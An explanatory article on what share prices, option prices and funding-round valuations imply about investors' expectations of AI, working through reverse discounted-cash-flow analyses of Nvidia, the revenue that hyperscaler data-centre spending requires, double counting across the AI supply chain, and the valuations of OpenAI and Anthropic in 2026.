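# What Share and Option Prices Imply About Expected AI Progress

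## What a price can reveal about expectations

A share is a claim on part of a company's future cash. Its price depends on how much cash investors expect the company to produce, so if they expect artificial intelligence (AI) to change that amount, the price changes too. Analysts work backward from the prices of shares, or of options (contracts to buy or sell shares at a set price), to try to infer what investors expect from AI. For example, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, joined the stock market in November 2026 at a value of $1.5 trillion (AP, *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO*, 2026). The hard part is telling whether investors pay that much because they think large but ordinary profits are likely or because they see a small chance that AI will remake the whole economy.

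### Present value and the discount rate

Money due later is worth less than money today, because money in hand can earn a return. On 4 December 2026 the ten-year US government bond yielded 5.02%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). At that rate $61.27 grows to $100 in ten years, so $61.27 is the present value of $100 due in ten years. In general, an amount C due in t years has the present value

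C / (1 + r)^t

where r is the discount rate, the yearly return that investors require.

For a share, the discount rate r is higher than the government bond yield. The company may earn less than investors expect, most likely in a bad economy, when they can least afford the loss. The extra return they require for bearing this risk is called the risk premium, and it has a large effect over long periods. At a discount rate of 10%, $100 received in ten years is worth $38.55 today, and at 15% it is worth $24.72.

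How large should the premium be? A classic answer is the capital asset pricing model, one of the theories that Chen and Kay (2026), in *Historical Developments in Probability Measures for Asset Pricing*, review:

E(Rᵢ) − R_f = βᵢ × [E(R_M) − R_f]

E(Rᵢ) is the return investors expect on share i, R_f is the return on a safe asset, and E(R_M) is the expected return on the market. The factor βᵢ (beta) measures how strongly the share moves with the market. Investors earn a premium only for this shared movement, because the risks specific to each company can cancel out when they hold many companies. Suppose the market is expected to return 4 percentage points more than government bonds and a chipmaker has a beta of 1.5. Investors then require 6 points above the bond yield, or about 11% a year if bonds yield about 5%. Neither beta nor the market's premium can be looked up, so analysts estimate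 beta from past returns and base the premium on history, surveys or assumption.

### One price, several unknowns

Adding up the present values of all future years gives a discounted cash flow valuation, or DCF:

P = C₁/(1 + r) + C₂/(1 + r)² + C₃/(1 + r)³ + …

If cash starts at C next year and then grows at a constant rate g for ever, each term equals the one before it multiplied by (1 + g)/(1 + r). As long as g is smaller than r, the series has a finite sum:

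P = C / (r − g)

If a share costs 100 and will pay 5 next year, the formula implies that r − g is 5%. A discount rate of 8% with growth of 3% fits, and so does a discount rate of 10% with growth of 5%. In the thirtieth year, the share would pay about 11.8 with 3% growth and about 20.6 with 5% growth. An analyst who knows only the price and next year's payment cannot work out either r or g, because there is one equation with two unknowns.

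Changes in price have the same problem. If the share rises from 100 to 125, investors may have raised their growth forecast from 3% to 4%, or lowered the return they require from 8% to 7%. The price also becomes more sensitive to the growth forecast as growth approaches the required return. With a required return of 8%, raising the growth forecast from 3% to 4% adds 25 to the price, while raising it from 6% to 7% adds 250. Forecast growth is close to the required return for fast-growing companies, which is one reason small disagreements about AI can produce large disagreements about what an AI company is worth.

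Cash is revenue multiplied by the share of it that the company keeps after costs, taxes and investment, and both are unknown. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, took the values that investors put on OpenAI and Anthropic in funding rounds in spring 2026, $852 billion and $965 billion, and solved for the revenue the two would need in ten years. With a discount rate of 15% and a cash margin that climbs to 25%, they need $2.79 trillion a year between them. With a discount rate of 10% and a margin that climbs to 40%, they need $733 billion. Each figure is an implied expectation, meaning the value of an unknown that makes the model reproduce the price. The two figures differ almost fourfold, and we can't tell from the valuations alone which is closer to what investors expected.

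Prices also move for reasons that have little to do with AI. On 23 November 2026 the shares of the chipmaker Nvidia rose by more than 30%, adding nearly $950 billion to its value. MarketWatch's *Short sellers get smoked as Nvidia tallies biggest one-day gain* (2026) called it the biggest one-day gain for any stock in US market history. The shares rose because Jensen Huang had returned as chief executive, 11 days after resigning. Investors may well have raised their forecasts of Nvidia's sales under Huang, but they had no obvious reason to expect more from AI technology than they had before.

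### Who receives the money

Money spent on AI passes through three groups of companies. Households and firms pay for subscriptions and metered use from AI developers, the companies that train and sell the most capable models. Developers spend much of this money on computing power, which they rent from hyperscalers (companies that run very large cloud data centres, such as Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon) and from other cloud firms such as Oracle and CoreWeave. The cloud firms buy processors from chipmakers, among them Nvidia, Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) and Broadcom. A fourth group, the firms that use AI in their own work, gains if AI saves them more than it costs.

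Anthropic's finances show how tangled the chain is. Peterson notes that 47% of its 2025 revenue came through cloud companies' marketplaces, which took about 16% of those sales in fees. Anthropic has also reportedly committed to spending at least $518 billion on infrastructure over about a decade. Its cloud partners therefore both sell its models and supply its infrastructure, and some of them build competing models. Adding up the AI revenue of every company in the chain can count the same dollar more than once, because a customer's payment to Anthropic can also become revenue for a cloud company and then for Nvidia.

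Chipmakers, hyperscalers and many of the firms that use AI have traded on stock markets for years, but AI developers are newer to them. Investors cannot buy Google's AI work separately from Alphabet's search and advertising business. Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. OpenAI has no public share price yet. It had filed preliminary papers by June (ABC News, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026), and in August its finance chief told staff to expect a listing in 2027 or sooner (Dina, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*, 2026).

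The closest substitute for a market price at an unlisted company is the valuation from its latest funding round. It is a weaker guide because only a few investors negotiate it, months may pass between rounds, and the shares they buy often carry protections that other shares lack. Multiplying the price of a protected share by the total number of shares can therefore overstate what the company is worth.

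News about OpenAI can move the share prices of other companies. Xinhua reported that on 4 December, media accounts put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $50 billion, roughly where it had been two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal target for the quarter. Oracle's shares fell to their lowest in more than three years, and AMD, Broadcom and CoreWeave dropped sharply. Nvidia lost 7.81% on the same day, but Xinhua linked that fall to a report that the company would miss a deadline for filing its accounts, so the day's losses can't all be attributed to weaker hopes for AI.

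### Revenue, productivity and transformation

AP's *Nvidia and other AI stocks drag down Wall Street* (2026) reported that investors in the same sell-off were asking whether AI would bring enough profit and productivity to justify the spending on chips and data centres. The revenue investors expect from AI, the productivity growth they expect from it, and the probability they assign to transformative AI are three separate things, though profit and productivity are often mentioned together as if they were the same.

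Share prices bear most directly on revenue, because that is where a company's cash comes from. Productivity, the amount that an hour of work produces, can change independently of revenue. A firm that moves its advertising budget from a search engine to a chatbot adds to AI revenue without producing anything more. When AI gets cheaper, productivity can rise with little added AI revenue. On the platform of Vercel, a cloud company, the volume of text that OpenAI's models handled nearly doubled between June and July 2026, Peterson reports, but its value at published prices grew by only about 15%. If competition keeps pushing prices down, AI could make the economy much more productive while its developers earn modest returns. Much of the gain might then go to workers and consumers, and share prices would not directly reflect it.

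Transformative AI means AI that changes economic growth on the scale of the industrial revolution. Investors can give a company a high share price without believing in transformative AI, since a company can be worth trillions of dollars in an economy that grows at its usual pace. They can also think transformative AI is possible when the share price is unremarkable. For example, investors who are indifferent to risk would pay 100 for a share if they were certain that the company's future cash was worth 100 per share today. They would pay the same if they saw a 95% chance that it was worth 80 and a 5% chance that a transformation made it worth 480, because the average is also 100.

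Today's listed companies also may not collect the gains from transformative AI. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), a theoretical paper for which AI agents produced the analysis, points out that founders and early investors hold much of the relevant ownership, and that some of it will be in firms that may not exist yet. The paper examines how this affects prices today. An investor could be sure that transformative AI is coming and still see little reason to pay more for Nvidia shares.

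### What "the market expects" means

A share price lets investors trade with one another even though they disagree. Anthropic's first day of trading was an extreme case. The company sold its shares at $83. They opened at $111.50, rose as high as $114.99, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion, and were trading at around $95 by mid-afternoon. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) quoted a commentator who found the swings unsurprising, given people's "wildly different opinions" about how profitable Anthropic would be.

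A price combines such opinions, but it does not count them equally. In a simple textbook model, each investor's bet grows with the gap between the price and what that investor thinks the share is worth, and with the investor's willingness to bear risk. Setting total demand equal to the number of shares gives

price = (w₁E₁ + w₂E₂ + …) − risk premium

where E₁ is the first investor's estimate, w₁ is that investor's portion of the market's total willingness to bear risk, and the premium is an amount of money. Say an optimist expects a share to be worth 140 and a pessimist expects 80. A poll would give 110. If the optimist is richer and can bear three times as much risk, the weights are three quarters and one quarter, and the average is 125 before the premium comes off. People who own no shares have no weight at all, however much they know about AI.

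The pessimist's estimate affects the price only if the pessimist bets against the share, usually by short selling, which means borrowing shares, selling them, and hoping to buy them back for less. The losses can be large. MarketWatch reported that short sellers were on track to lose more than $12 billion on the morning of Nvidia's record rise, although they were still well ahead since late October. A pessimist who won't take that risk stays out, and the price moves towards the optimist's estimate.

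Investors also buy shares for reasons other than a high forecast. Someone who fears that AI will take away their income might hold AI shares as a kind of insurance, because the shares should do well if that happens. *Hedging the Singularity* argues that this demand can push the prices of AI companies above those of other companies. A price therefore reflects both beliefs and attitudes to risk. So do the risk-neutral probabilities that analysts extract from option prices, which Chen and Kay carefully distinguish from real frequencies.

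To say that "the market expects" something therefore means that a single investor with a stated attitude to risk would have to believe it for the price to make sense. Perhaps no actual investor believes it, and it may turn out to be wrong.

Analysts infer such beliefs from prices in four main ways. A reverse discounted cash flow (DCF) analysis assumes a discount rate and a profit margin, then solves for the growth or revenue needed to justify today's price. Option prices give odds on particular outcomes, since the right to buy a share at twice today's price is worth using only if the share more than doubles. Event studies measure the abnormal return in the days around a piece of AI news, which is the part of a share's movement that its usual relation to the market does not explain. Analysts also compare the returns of firms whose value should depend heavily on AI with those of firms whose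 value should not.

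## Working backwards from Nvidia's price to its future sales

A reverse DCF starts with a company's market value (share price times number of shares) and works back to a forecast of cash flows that would produce it. The analyst assumes values for all the unknowns except one, usually revenue growth, and solves for that one.

Nvidia suits the method because nearly all of its revenue depends on AI. Its data-centre business, which sells the processors that train and run AI models, brought in about 93% of the company's revenue in the quarter ending 25 October 2026, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026).

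### The calculation

A simple version has seven inputs:

- Market value: $4 trillion. Hong (2026), in *Wall Street just put a $1 trillion price on Jensen Huang*, gave this as the approximate figure during trading on 23 November.
- Current revenue: $463.2 billion a year, which is four times the $115.8 billion that Nvidia reported for the quarter.
- Cash margin: 40% of revenue.
- Growth phase: five years in which revenue grows at a constant rate g, the unknown.
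- Fade: five more years in which growth falls in equal steps from g to its long-run rate.
- Terminal growth, meaning the long-run rate: 3% a year for ever.
- Discount rate: 11%.

The market value and revenue are reported figures, and the rest are assumptions. Nvidia's net income was 56% of its revenue in the latest quarter, and the assumed cash margin is lower, at 40%, to allow for investment and for competition that lowers prices. Nvidia already expects some pressure, and it forecast that its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of its products, would fall from 74.8% to between 71% and 72% in the next quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The discount rate is the one calculated earlier for a chipmaker with a beta of 1.5 when government bonds yield about 5%.

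Even the reported figures are slightly uncertain. Nvidia published them in an earnings announcement, but Combs (2026), in *Nvidia misses SEC filing deadline*, reported that it then failed to file its full quarterly report on time because of problems with its internal controls over financial reporting.

If Rₜ is revenue in year t, the equation to solve is

4,000 = 0.40 × [R₁/1.11 + R₂/1.11² + … + R₁₀/1.11¹⁰] + 0.40 × R₁₀ × 1.03 / [(0.11 − 0.03) × 1.11¹⁰]

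with all amounts in billions of dollars. The last term is the value of all the cash after year ten. It uses the constant-growth formula, P = C/(r − g), and then discounts the result back by ten years. The unknown growth rate is hidden inside every R, so the analyst finds it by trial. Growth of 12% gives a value of $3.88 trillion, which is too low, and 13% gives $4.09 trillion, which is too high. At 12.6% the two sides match.

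On that path, revenue is $522 billion in the first year and about $1.16 trillion in the tenth. The cash from those ten years is worth $1.89 trillion today. The other $2.11 trillion, more than half of Nvidia's market value, comes from cash that arrives after 2036. It is very hard to predict what AI chips will look like then or who will make them.

Growth of 12.6% a year is slow for Nvidia, whose revenue rose 20% in the latest quarter alone. The company expects revenue to grow by about 75% in fiscal 2028, which ends in January 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026). Including Nvidia's forecast for the current quarter, fiscal 2027 revenue should be between $400 billion and $440 billion, so 75% growth would bring fiscal 2028 revenue to at least $700 billion. The path with 12.6% growth doesn't reach that level until its fourth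 year.

At a 40% margin, the company's outlook of $700 billion in revenue would produce $280 billion of cash. With a price of $4 trillion and a discount rate of 11%, the formula P = C/(r − g) then gives growth of 4% a year from then on. Investors who accepted the outlook would therefore need hardly any further growth to justify the price. Presumably they doubted that revenue would get so high, that it would stay there, or that Nvidia would keep 40% of it as cash. Or they wanted a return well above 11%.

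There is some evidence of doubt about revenue. In August Nvidia forecast 70% growth for the same year, when analysts expected 45%, according to The Brussels Times' *Nvidia gains $360 billion in market value* (2026). The forecast of $130 billion for the quarter that ends in January 2027 would be a 12% rise, but that quarter has an extra week, so revenue per week would rise by only about 4%.

### How far the answer depends on the assumptions

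The table changes the assumptions and solves for growth again. Each row keeps the other inputs as they were.

| Inputs | Implied growth in the growth phase | Revenue in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Base case | 12.6% a year | $1.16 trillion |
| Discount rate of 9% | 7.0% | $0.81 trillion |
| Discount rate of 13% | 17.4% | $1.57 trillion |
| Cash margin of 55% | 6.7% | $0.80 trillion |
| Cash margin of 25% | 21.6% | $2.01 trillion |
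| Growth phase of 3 years | 15.8% | $1.13 trillion |
| Growth phase of 10 years | 9.3% | $1.13 trillion |
| Terminal growth of 4% | 10.8% | $1.07 trillion |
| Terminal growth of 2% | 14.2% | $1.25 trillion |
| Discount rate of 9%, margin of 55% | 1.4% | $0.56 trillion |
| Discount rate of 13%, margin of 25% | 26.8% | $2.72 trillion |
| Market value of $3 trillion | 7.2% | $0.83 trillion |
| Market value of $6 trillion | 20.3% | $1.86 trillion |

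The discount rate and the margin matter most. Changing both together raises the implied revenue almost fivefold, from $0.56 trillion to $2.72 trillion, though none of the values used is unusual. Nvidia would hardly have to grow over five years to reach the lower figure, but it would need almost six times its present revenue to reach the higher one.

Assuming a longer or shorter growth phase changes the implied growth rate a great deal but barely changes the implied revenue in ten years. Nvidia has to produce a certain amount of cash to be worth $4 trillion, and it can do that by growing quickly for a short time or more slowly for longer. An implied growth rate therefore means little unless the analyst also says how long the growth lasts.

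The last two rows show how much implied growth could have changed within that autumn. Nvidia's value was nearing $6 trillion on 6 October, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia on Verge of Becoming First Company With $6 Trillion Market Value* (2026). Hong put it at roughly $3 trillion at the close on Friday 20 November, the last trading day before the chief executive's return. A reverse DCF run that evening would have given implied growth of 7.2%, and one run on the Monday would have given 12.6%, though the news in between was about Nvidia's management, not AI.

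Another problem with solving for one growth rate is that investors may not have a single forecast in mind. Suppose they see a 90% chance that Nvidia's revenue grows by only 3% a year for ever, and a 10% chance of a boom. With the base-case margin and discount rate, Nvidia would again be worth $4 trillion if the boom meant growth of about 43% a year for five years, followed by the usual fade. Revenue in ten years would be $6.5 trillion with the boom and $0.62 trillion without it, whereas the reverse DCF gives a single figure of $1.16 trillion.

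### From revenue to chips

Revenue is some distance from AI progress. An analyst who wants to know how much computing power investors expect can go one step further and convert the revenue into chips:

chips from all makers = Nvidia's revenue × data-centre share ÷ price per chip ÷ Nvidia's share of the market

Nvidia's data-centre revenue is currently running at about $431 billion a year. At an illustrative price of $30,000 per AI chip, including the networking and other equipment sold with it, that revenue would come from about 14 million chips a year. If Nvidia has 90% of the market, all makers together sell about 16 million.

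The conversion needs three more assumptions about the future, which are harder to pin down than the financial ones. The first is how quickly the price of computing will fall. Chips improve, so it makes sense to count in chips of today's power and estimate the fall in price for that much computing. The other two are Nvidia's market share and its margin. Its share could shrink, and a company that loses its lead will probably lose some of its margin too, so these two inputs tend to move together.

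In one scenario, Nvidia keeps its lead, with a 55% cash margin and 90% of the market, and the price of a given amount of computing doesn't fall. The table's implied revenue of $0.80 trillion then corresponds to about 27 million chips a year from all makers in ten years, less than twice the present number.

In another scenario, rivals catch up. Nvidia's margin drops to 25% and its market share to 20%, and the price of computing falls by 30% a year, so a chip that costs $30,000 today eventually costs about $850. The implied revenue is $2.01 trillion, which corresponds to 11 billion chips a year. Assumptions in between (a 40% margin, a 60% market share, and prices falling by 15% a year) give about 300 million chips a year.

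All of these fit a market value of $4 trillion. The largest count is about 400 times the smallest, so the share price is almost useless for forecasting computing power without other evidence about prices and competition. A high share price could mean that investors expect a vast amount of AI, or that they expect Nvidia to keep charging a lot for a fairly modest amount. News that chips were about to become cheap and plentiful might be very good for AI progress but bad for the shares.

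### Checking the hurdles set in 2023 and 2024

Most analysts who ran reverse DCFs on Nvidia a few years ago concluded that its price was absurd. Nvidia's later results show which parts of their calculations held up.

On 22 November 2023, when Nvidia's shares cost $484 ($48.40 adjusted for a later ten-for-one split), the research firm New Constructs published three scenarios for the company. In all three, revenue grew by 101% in fiscal 2024 and 47% in fiscal 2025, as analysts then forecast, and afterwards at a constant rate until fiscal 2038.

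| Value per share before the split | After-tax operating margin | Yearly growth after fiscal 2025 | Revenue in fiscal 2038 | After-tax operating profit in fiscal 2038 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $484 | 38% | 25% | $1.45 trillion | $549.5 billion |
| $290 | 35% | 20% | $855 billion | $296 billion |
| $206 | 26.1% | 20% | $855 billion | $223 billion |

New Constructs thought the expectations behind the $484 price were "much too high for any reasonable investor to believe". It pointed out that revenue of $1.45 trillion would exceed Mexico's 2022 GDP.

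Nvidia's revenue is far above even the most demanding path. Growth of 25% a year would have brought it to about $125 billion in fiscal 2027, but Nvidia took in $212 billion in the second and third quarters of that year alone. Its current revenue of $463 billion a year is roughly what the $484 scenario required in fiscal 2033.

Profits have risen just as fast. Nvidia's net income in the latest quarter was $65.3 billion, or about $261 billion at a yearly rate, which is already more than the $223 billion of after-tax operating profit in the $206 scenario for fiscal 2038. Net income also includes interest and gains on investments, but after-tax operating profit is above the scenario's figure too. Operating income before tax was $77.5 billion for the quarter, or $310 billion at a yearly rate, and tax would have to take more than 28% of it to bring it below $223 billion.

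New Constructs' arithmetic may have been sound. A reverse DCF calculates how much revenue must grow, at a given margin and discount rate, for the share price to be fair. The claim that no company could achieve that growth is a separate forecast about demand for AI and the strength of Nvidia's competitors, and the model provides no evidence for it. Comparing the required revenue with Mexico's output helps readers picture its size, but it is weak evidence about how many chips people will buy.

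Nvidia's results don't prove that $484 was a fair price either, since the recent profits may not last. Nvidia's latest earnings per share imply 24.2 billion shares, so the $206 scenario ($20.60 after the split) values the company at about $500 billion. At its current rate, Nvidia earns that in less than two years. The actual price of $484 ($48.40 after the split) values it at about $1.17 trillion, which Nvidia would take four and a half years to earn, or longer if future profits are discounted. The most pessimistic of the three valuations now looks much too low. Whether profits justify the actual 2023 price still depends partly on what happens around 2030.

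Two articles in *Fortune* used a shorter method. In *Nvidia’s A.I.-fueled profit beat has investors cheering*, Tully (2023) assumed that shareholders wanted a return of 10% a year for seven years, which roughly doubles a company's value. Nvidia was worth $1.19 trillion in August 2023, so it needed to be worth nearly $2.4 trillion by 2030. Tully divided that value by a price-earnings ratio, the number of dollars investors pay for each dollar of yearly profit. At a ratio of 23, Nvidia needed a yearly profit of $104 billion, which Tully thought unachievable. Nvidia earned $125 billion in the two quarters to October 2026. Tully's article also quoted David Trainer, who runs New Constructs. He called the valuation "ridiculous" and advised people to wait for the shares to fall by around 80%.

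By June 2024 its value had risen to $3.10 trillion, and Tully (2024), in *Nvidia stock forecast*, repeated the exercise:

required profit = $6.2 trillion ÷ 30 ≈ $207 billion a year by mid-2031

Tully called the chances of this remote. Nvidia passed that rate nearly five years early.

Yet the people who bought at that point have not done especially well. The shares cost $125 on 12 June 2024, and *Nvidia Shares Slide 8%* (Faisal, 2026) puts them at $139.58 around noon on 4 December 2026. That 12% gain over two and a half years works out to less than 5% a year, well short of the 10% that Tully took as the minimum. Profits grew enormously, but the price-earnings ratio fell from about 73 in June 2024, based on the previous year's profit, to about 13 in December 2026, based on profit at the current yearly rate.

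Tully also warned that Nvidia could be a great success and still a poor investment. For buyers in June 2024, that warning has so far proved much more accurate than the profit forecast. The profit hurdle was too low because it assumed a price-to-earnings ratio of 30. At a ratio of 13, a value of $6.2 trillion would require a yearly profit of $477 billion. But someone who bought in November 2023 at the equivalent of $48.40, a price New Constructs considered unreasonable, has almost tripled their money.

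### How long the boom lasts

Most of these disagreements are about the fade, the speed at which an unusually profitable company becomes an ordinary one. Trainer argued in 2024 that high margins attract competitors, and that investors were wrong to treat Nvidia's advantage as permanent. Most economists would agree that high margins attract competitors, but that principle doesn't establish when margins will fall. Nvidia kept 57 cents of each dollar of sales as net profit in the quarter reported in May 2024, and 56 cents in the quarter reported in November 2026. Tully had assumed that the figure would drop to 35 cents by 2031, which may still happen.

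Running the DCF forwards shows how much the fade affects the valuation. Suppose revenue reaches $700 billion next year, Nvidia keeps 55% of it as cash, and investors require an 11% annual return. If growth then drops immediately from 75% to 3% and stays there, the company is worth $4.8 trillion. If growth instead falls to 3% in equal steps over three years (51%, 27%, 3%), it is worth $8.3 trillion. If the fall takes six years, it is worth $17.7 trillion.

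An analyst can therefore accept every reported figure and still arrive at a value more than four times the market price, by assuming that growth slows gradually. That assumption is demanding, because Nvidia's customers would have to be spending about $3.5 trillion a year with the company by the sixth year. Investors in November 2026 were not counting on that. The market value of $4 trillion was below even the $4.8 trillion implied by one more year of fast growth, so investors expected lower revenue or thinner margins than that case assumes, or they required a return of more than 11% a year for taking the risk.

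## How much revenue data-centre spending and AI valuations require

Nvidia's customers have to earn back what they spend on its products. The revenue they need for this is different from the revenue that their share prices imply. Suppose a company needs a 10% return on a $100 data centre that lasts forever. The data centre must make a profit of $10 a year. If investors who also want 10% value it at $150, they are counting on $15 a year. If it made $12 a year, the data centre would be a good investment, but the shares would be too expensive.

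### What one year of spending has to earn

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan capital spending of $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Amazon expects to spend about $220 billion, Alphabet $195 billion to $205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion, and Meta $135 billion to $145 billion. In the third quarter, the four companies spent more than $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. Fitzgerald thinks their spending is likely to reach $1 trillion in 2027.

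The total depends on what counts as spending. EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026) cites a July estimate of nearly $800 billion from the data firm FactSet. That estimate includes prepayments by customers and finance leases (long leases that work much like buying on credit). Some of the spending is also unrelated to AI. Amazon's cloud business accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in spending in the third quarter. Ehsan's *Jensen Huang Said Compute Equals Revenue* attributes to AI $545 billion of the $725 billion in plans announced by the spring, or about three quarters. Applying the same fraction to the latest total gives roughly $550 billion.

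To find the revenue this spending requires, an analyst first converts the purchase price into a yearly charge:

A = K × r / [1 − (1 + r)^−n]

K is the purchase price, r the required return and n the number of years the asset lasts. Lenders use the same formula to set mortgage payments. Each year's charge covers depreciation (the value the asset loses as it ages) and a return on the money still invested in it.

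Alphabet says that about 65% of its third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years. The other 35% went on data centres, with lives of seven to 40 years. If the same split holds for all four companies, the $550 billion consists of $357.5 billion of equipment and $192.5 billion of buildings. Assume that the buildings last 20 years, that the required return is 10%, and that electricity, staff, maintenance and sales cost $70 billion a year. Ignoring tax, the revenue needed is

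$82 billion (equipment) + $23 billion (buildings) + $70 billion (operating costs) ≈ $175 billion a year

The 2026 purchases alone must bring in this much revenue every year for six years. If the companies spent the same amount each year, they would need six times as much annual revenue by the sixth year, about $1.05 trillion.

### How long a chip keeps earning

The equipment might not last six years. A chip can stop being worth running long before it breaks, because newer chips do the same work with less electricity. The table compares the yearly revenue needed if servers last six years and if they last three.

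| Assumptions | Six-year servers | Three-year servers |
|---|---|---|
| As above | $175 billion | $236 billion |
| Required return of 15% | $195 billion | $257 billion |
| Operating costs twice as high | $245 billion | $306 billion |
| All $730 billion is for AI, with operating costs in proportion | $232 billion | $314 billion |

Halving the servers' life raises the revenue needed by about 35%. The yearly charge for the servers rises by 75%, but the cost of the buildings and electricity stays the same. In the companies' accounts, the yearly charge for equipment doubles if the cost is spread evenly: $357.5 billion of equipment reduces reported profit by about $60 billion a year over six years, or by $119 billion a year over three. A company that assumes six years therefore reports higher profits at first than one that assumes three, although both have paid out the same cash. If it has to replace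 the equipment after three years, it must write off half the purchase price.

A fixed life is itself a simplification, because the rent a chip can command usually falls gradually. If it falls by 30% a year, the equipment must bring in $153 billion in its first year and $26 billion in its sixth to earn a 10% return over six years. Buildings and operating costs raise the first-year requirement to $246 billion, more than in the three-year case. Because so much of the revenue must come early, a data centre that stands half empty for its first two years may never make up the shortfall.

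### Why published estimates range from $600 billion to $2 trillion

David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, made the best-known early estimate in *AI's $600B Question* (2024). He started with Nvidia's expected data-centre revenue of $150 billion a year and doubled it to include the rest of a data centre's costs, such as energy and buildings. He doubled it again so that the companies using the chips could earn a gross margin of 50%. The result, $600 billion, is the revenue that one year's worth of chips must generate over their lifetime.

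In 2025 the bank JPMorgan calculated that AI investment through 2030 would need about $650 billion of revenue a year, indefinitely, to earn a 10% return. The consulting firm Bain estimated the same year that AI companies would need $2 trillion a year by 2030. Bain expected them to invest about $500 billion a year by then, and it calculated the matching revenue from cloud companies' usual ratio of investment to revenue.

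| Estimate | Spending covered | Revenue needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sequoia, 2024 | One year's chips, with the data centres to run them | $600 billion over the chips' life |
| JPMorgan, 2025 | AI investment through 2030 | $650 billion a year, indefinitely |
| Bain, 2025 | About $500 billion a year | $2 trillion a year by 2030 |

JPMorgan's figure is much lower than Bain's partly because it is based on a less demanding requirement. JPMorgan estimated the revenue needed to give investors a 10% return. Bain estimated the revenue the industry would need to keep investing at that pace while spending a normal proportion of its revenue, roughly a quarter. Cahn's figure also includes a margin for the companies that rent computing power and sell AI to final customers. The $175 billion calculated above includes only what the owners of the data centres must receive, so final customers would have to pay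 more.

Companies now spend more than each of the three estimates assumed. Applied to Nvidia's current data-centre revenue of $431 billion a year, Cahn's method would give a required revenue of $1.72 trillion. The four companies' AI spending in 2026 already exceeds the annual amount Bain expected for 2030.

*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) reports a newer projection from Goldman Sachs, in which AI capital spending rises from about $765 billion in 2026 to $1.6 trillion in 2031. If spending grows steadily, the total over those six years is $6.9 trillion. If servers last six years and the cost ratios are the same as before, the data centres would need to earn about $2.2 trillion a year by 2031.

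None of these figures is a revenue forecast or comes from a share price. They are still some evidence of what executives believe, because the companies are giving up a lot of cash. Fitzgerald calculates that the four companies' combined free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, was $62 billion over the latest 12 months, down from $209 billion a year earlier. But executives may also invest because they fear falling behind a rival, even if they doubt the industry as a whole will earn a good return.

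### Separating AI from the rest of a hyperscaler

To find what investors are paying for a hyperscaler's AI business, an analyst has to subtract the value of everything else the company owns, such as Amazon's shop or Alphabet's search engine:

value of AI business = market value − value of other businesses

Small errors in valuing a company's other businesses cause large errors in the estimated value of its AI business. If a company is worth $3 trillion and its other businesses are worth $2.5 trillion, AI accounts for the remaining $500 billion. An analyst who values the other businesses 10% higher, at $2.75 trillion, would attribute only $250 billion to AI, half as much.

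It is also hard to separate AI from these companies' other businesses. AI may improve Alphabet's advertising, and it may draw users away from its search engine, so any estimate of what search would be worth without AI is a guess. Amazon told investors in October that customers who spend more on AI also buy more of its ordinary storage and computing. It said its cloud business could reach $1 trillion of revenue in five to ten years, without separating AI from the rest. Meta rents out little computing power, and most of what it gains from AI so far would show up as advertising sales.

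### Counting the same dollar more than once

Adding up revenue across the industry can also mislead, because it counts the same money more than once. Suppose customers pay an AI developer $100. The developer spends $60 of it on cloud computing, and the cloud company spends $40 of that on infrastructure. According to Ehsan, Jensen Huang has put Nvidia's part at $35 of every $50 spent on AI infrastructure, so Nvidia receives $28. The three companies together report $188 of AI revenue, but customers have paid only $100. An analyst can avoid this by counting only what final customers pay, or by adding up what each company keeps after paying its suppliers.

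In practice, these payments arrive at different times. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers a chip, while the chip's owner collects rent for years afterwards. During a building boom, chip revenue can therefore be far larger than the revenue from selling AI. Nvidia's data centre business currently takes in more than three times as much as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

Some of AI developers' funding also comes from their own suppliers. Nvidia and Amazon took part in OpenAI's $122 billion funding round in March (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). Google, Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC were among the large early investors in Anthropic's share sale (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO seeks up to $64.4B at a $1.4 trillion valuation*). If a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a developer and the developer spends it on chips, the chipmaker's revenue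 rises even though no customer has bought any AI. Wang and Chen warn that the valuations of AI developers may depend partly on such circular financing.

Companies' profits are safer to add together than their revenues, because each company subtracts what it paid the others. Market values are also safer to add, except that Microsoft's includes its stake in OpenAI, so adding the full values of both companies counts that stake twice.

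### What OpenAI's and Anthropic's valuations require

OpenAI and Anthropic have no large older business to subtract, which makes them the most direct test of what investors expect from selling AI.

*Anthropic's quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of $68 billion. That was more than 11 times its revenue a year earlier. Quarter-on-quarter growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. The company made an operating loss of $536 million. Excluding share-based pay and charitable contributions, it made an operating profit of $2.5 billion, or 15% of revenue.

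Published valuations of Anthropic imply different share counts. *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) gives a closing price of $97, so its valuation implies about 13.4 billion shares. AP had valued the company at $1.5 trillion at the lower offer price of $83, which implies about 18.1 billion. The larger count presumably includes shares that employees and others have a right to receive later. Their holders will be entitled to part of any future profit, so it makes sense to include those shares, and at $97 the company is then worth about $1.75 trillion.

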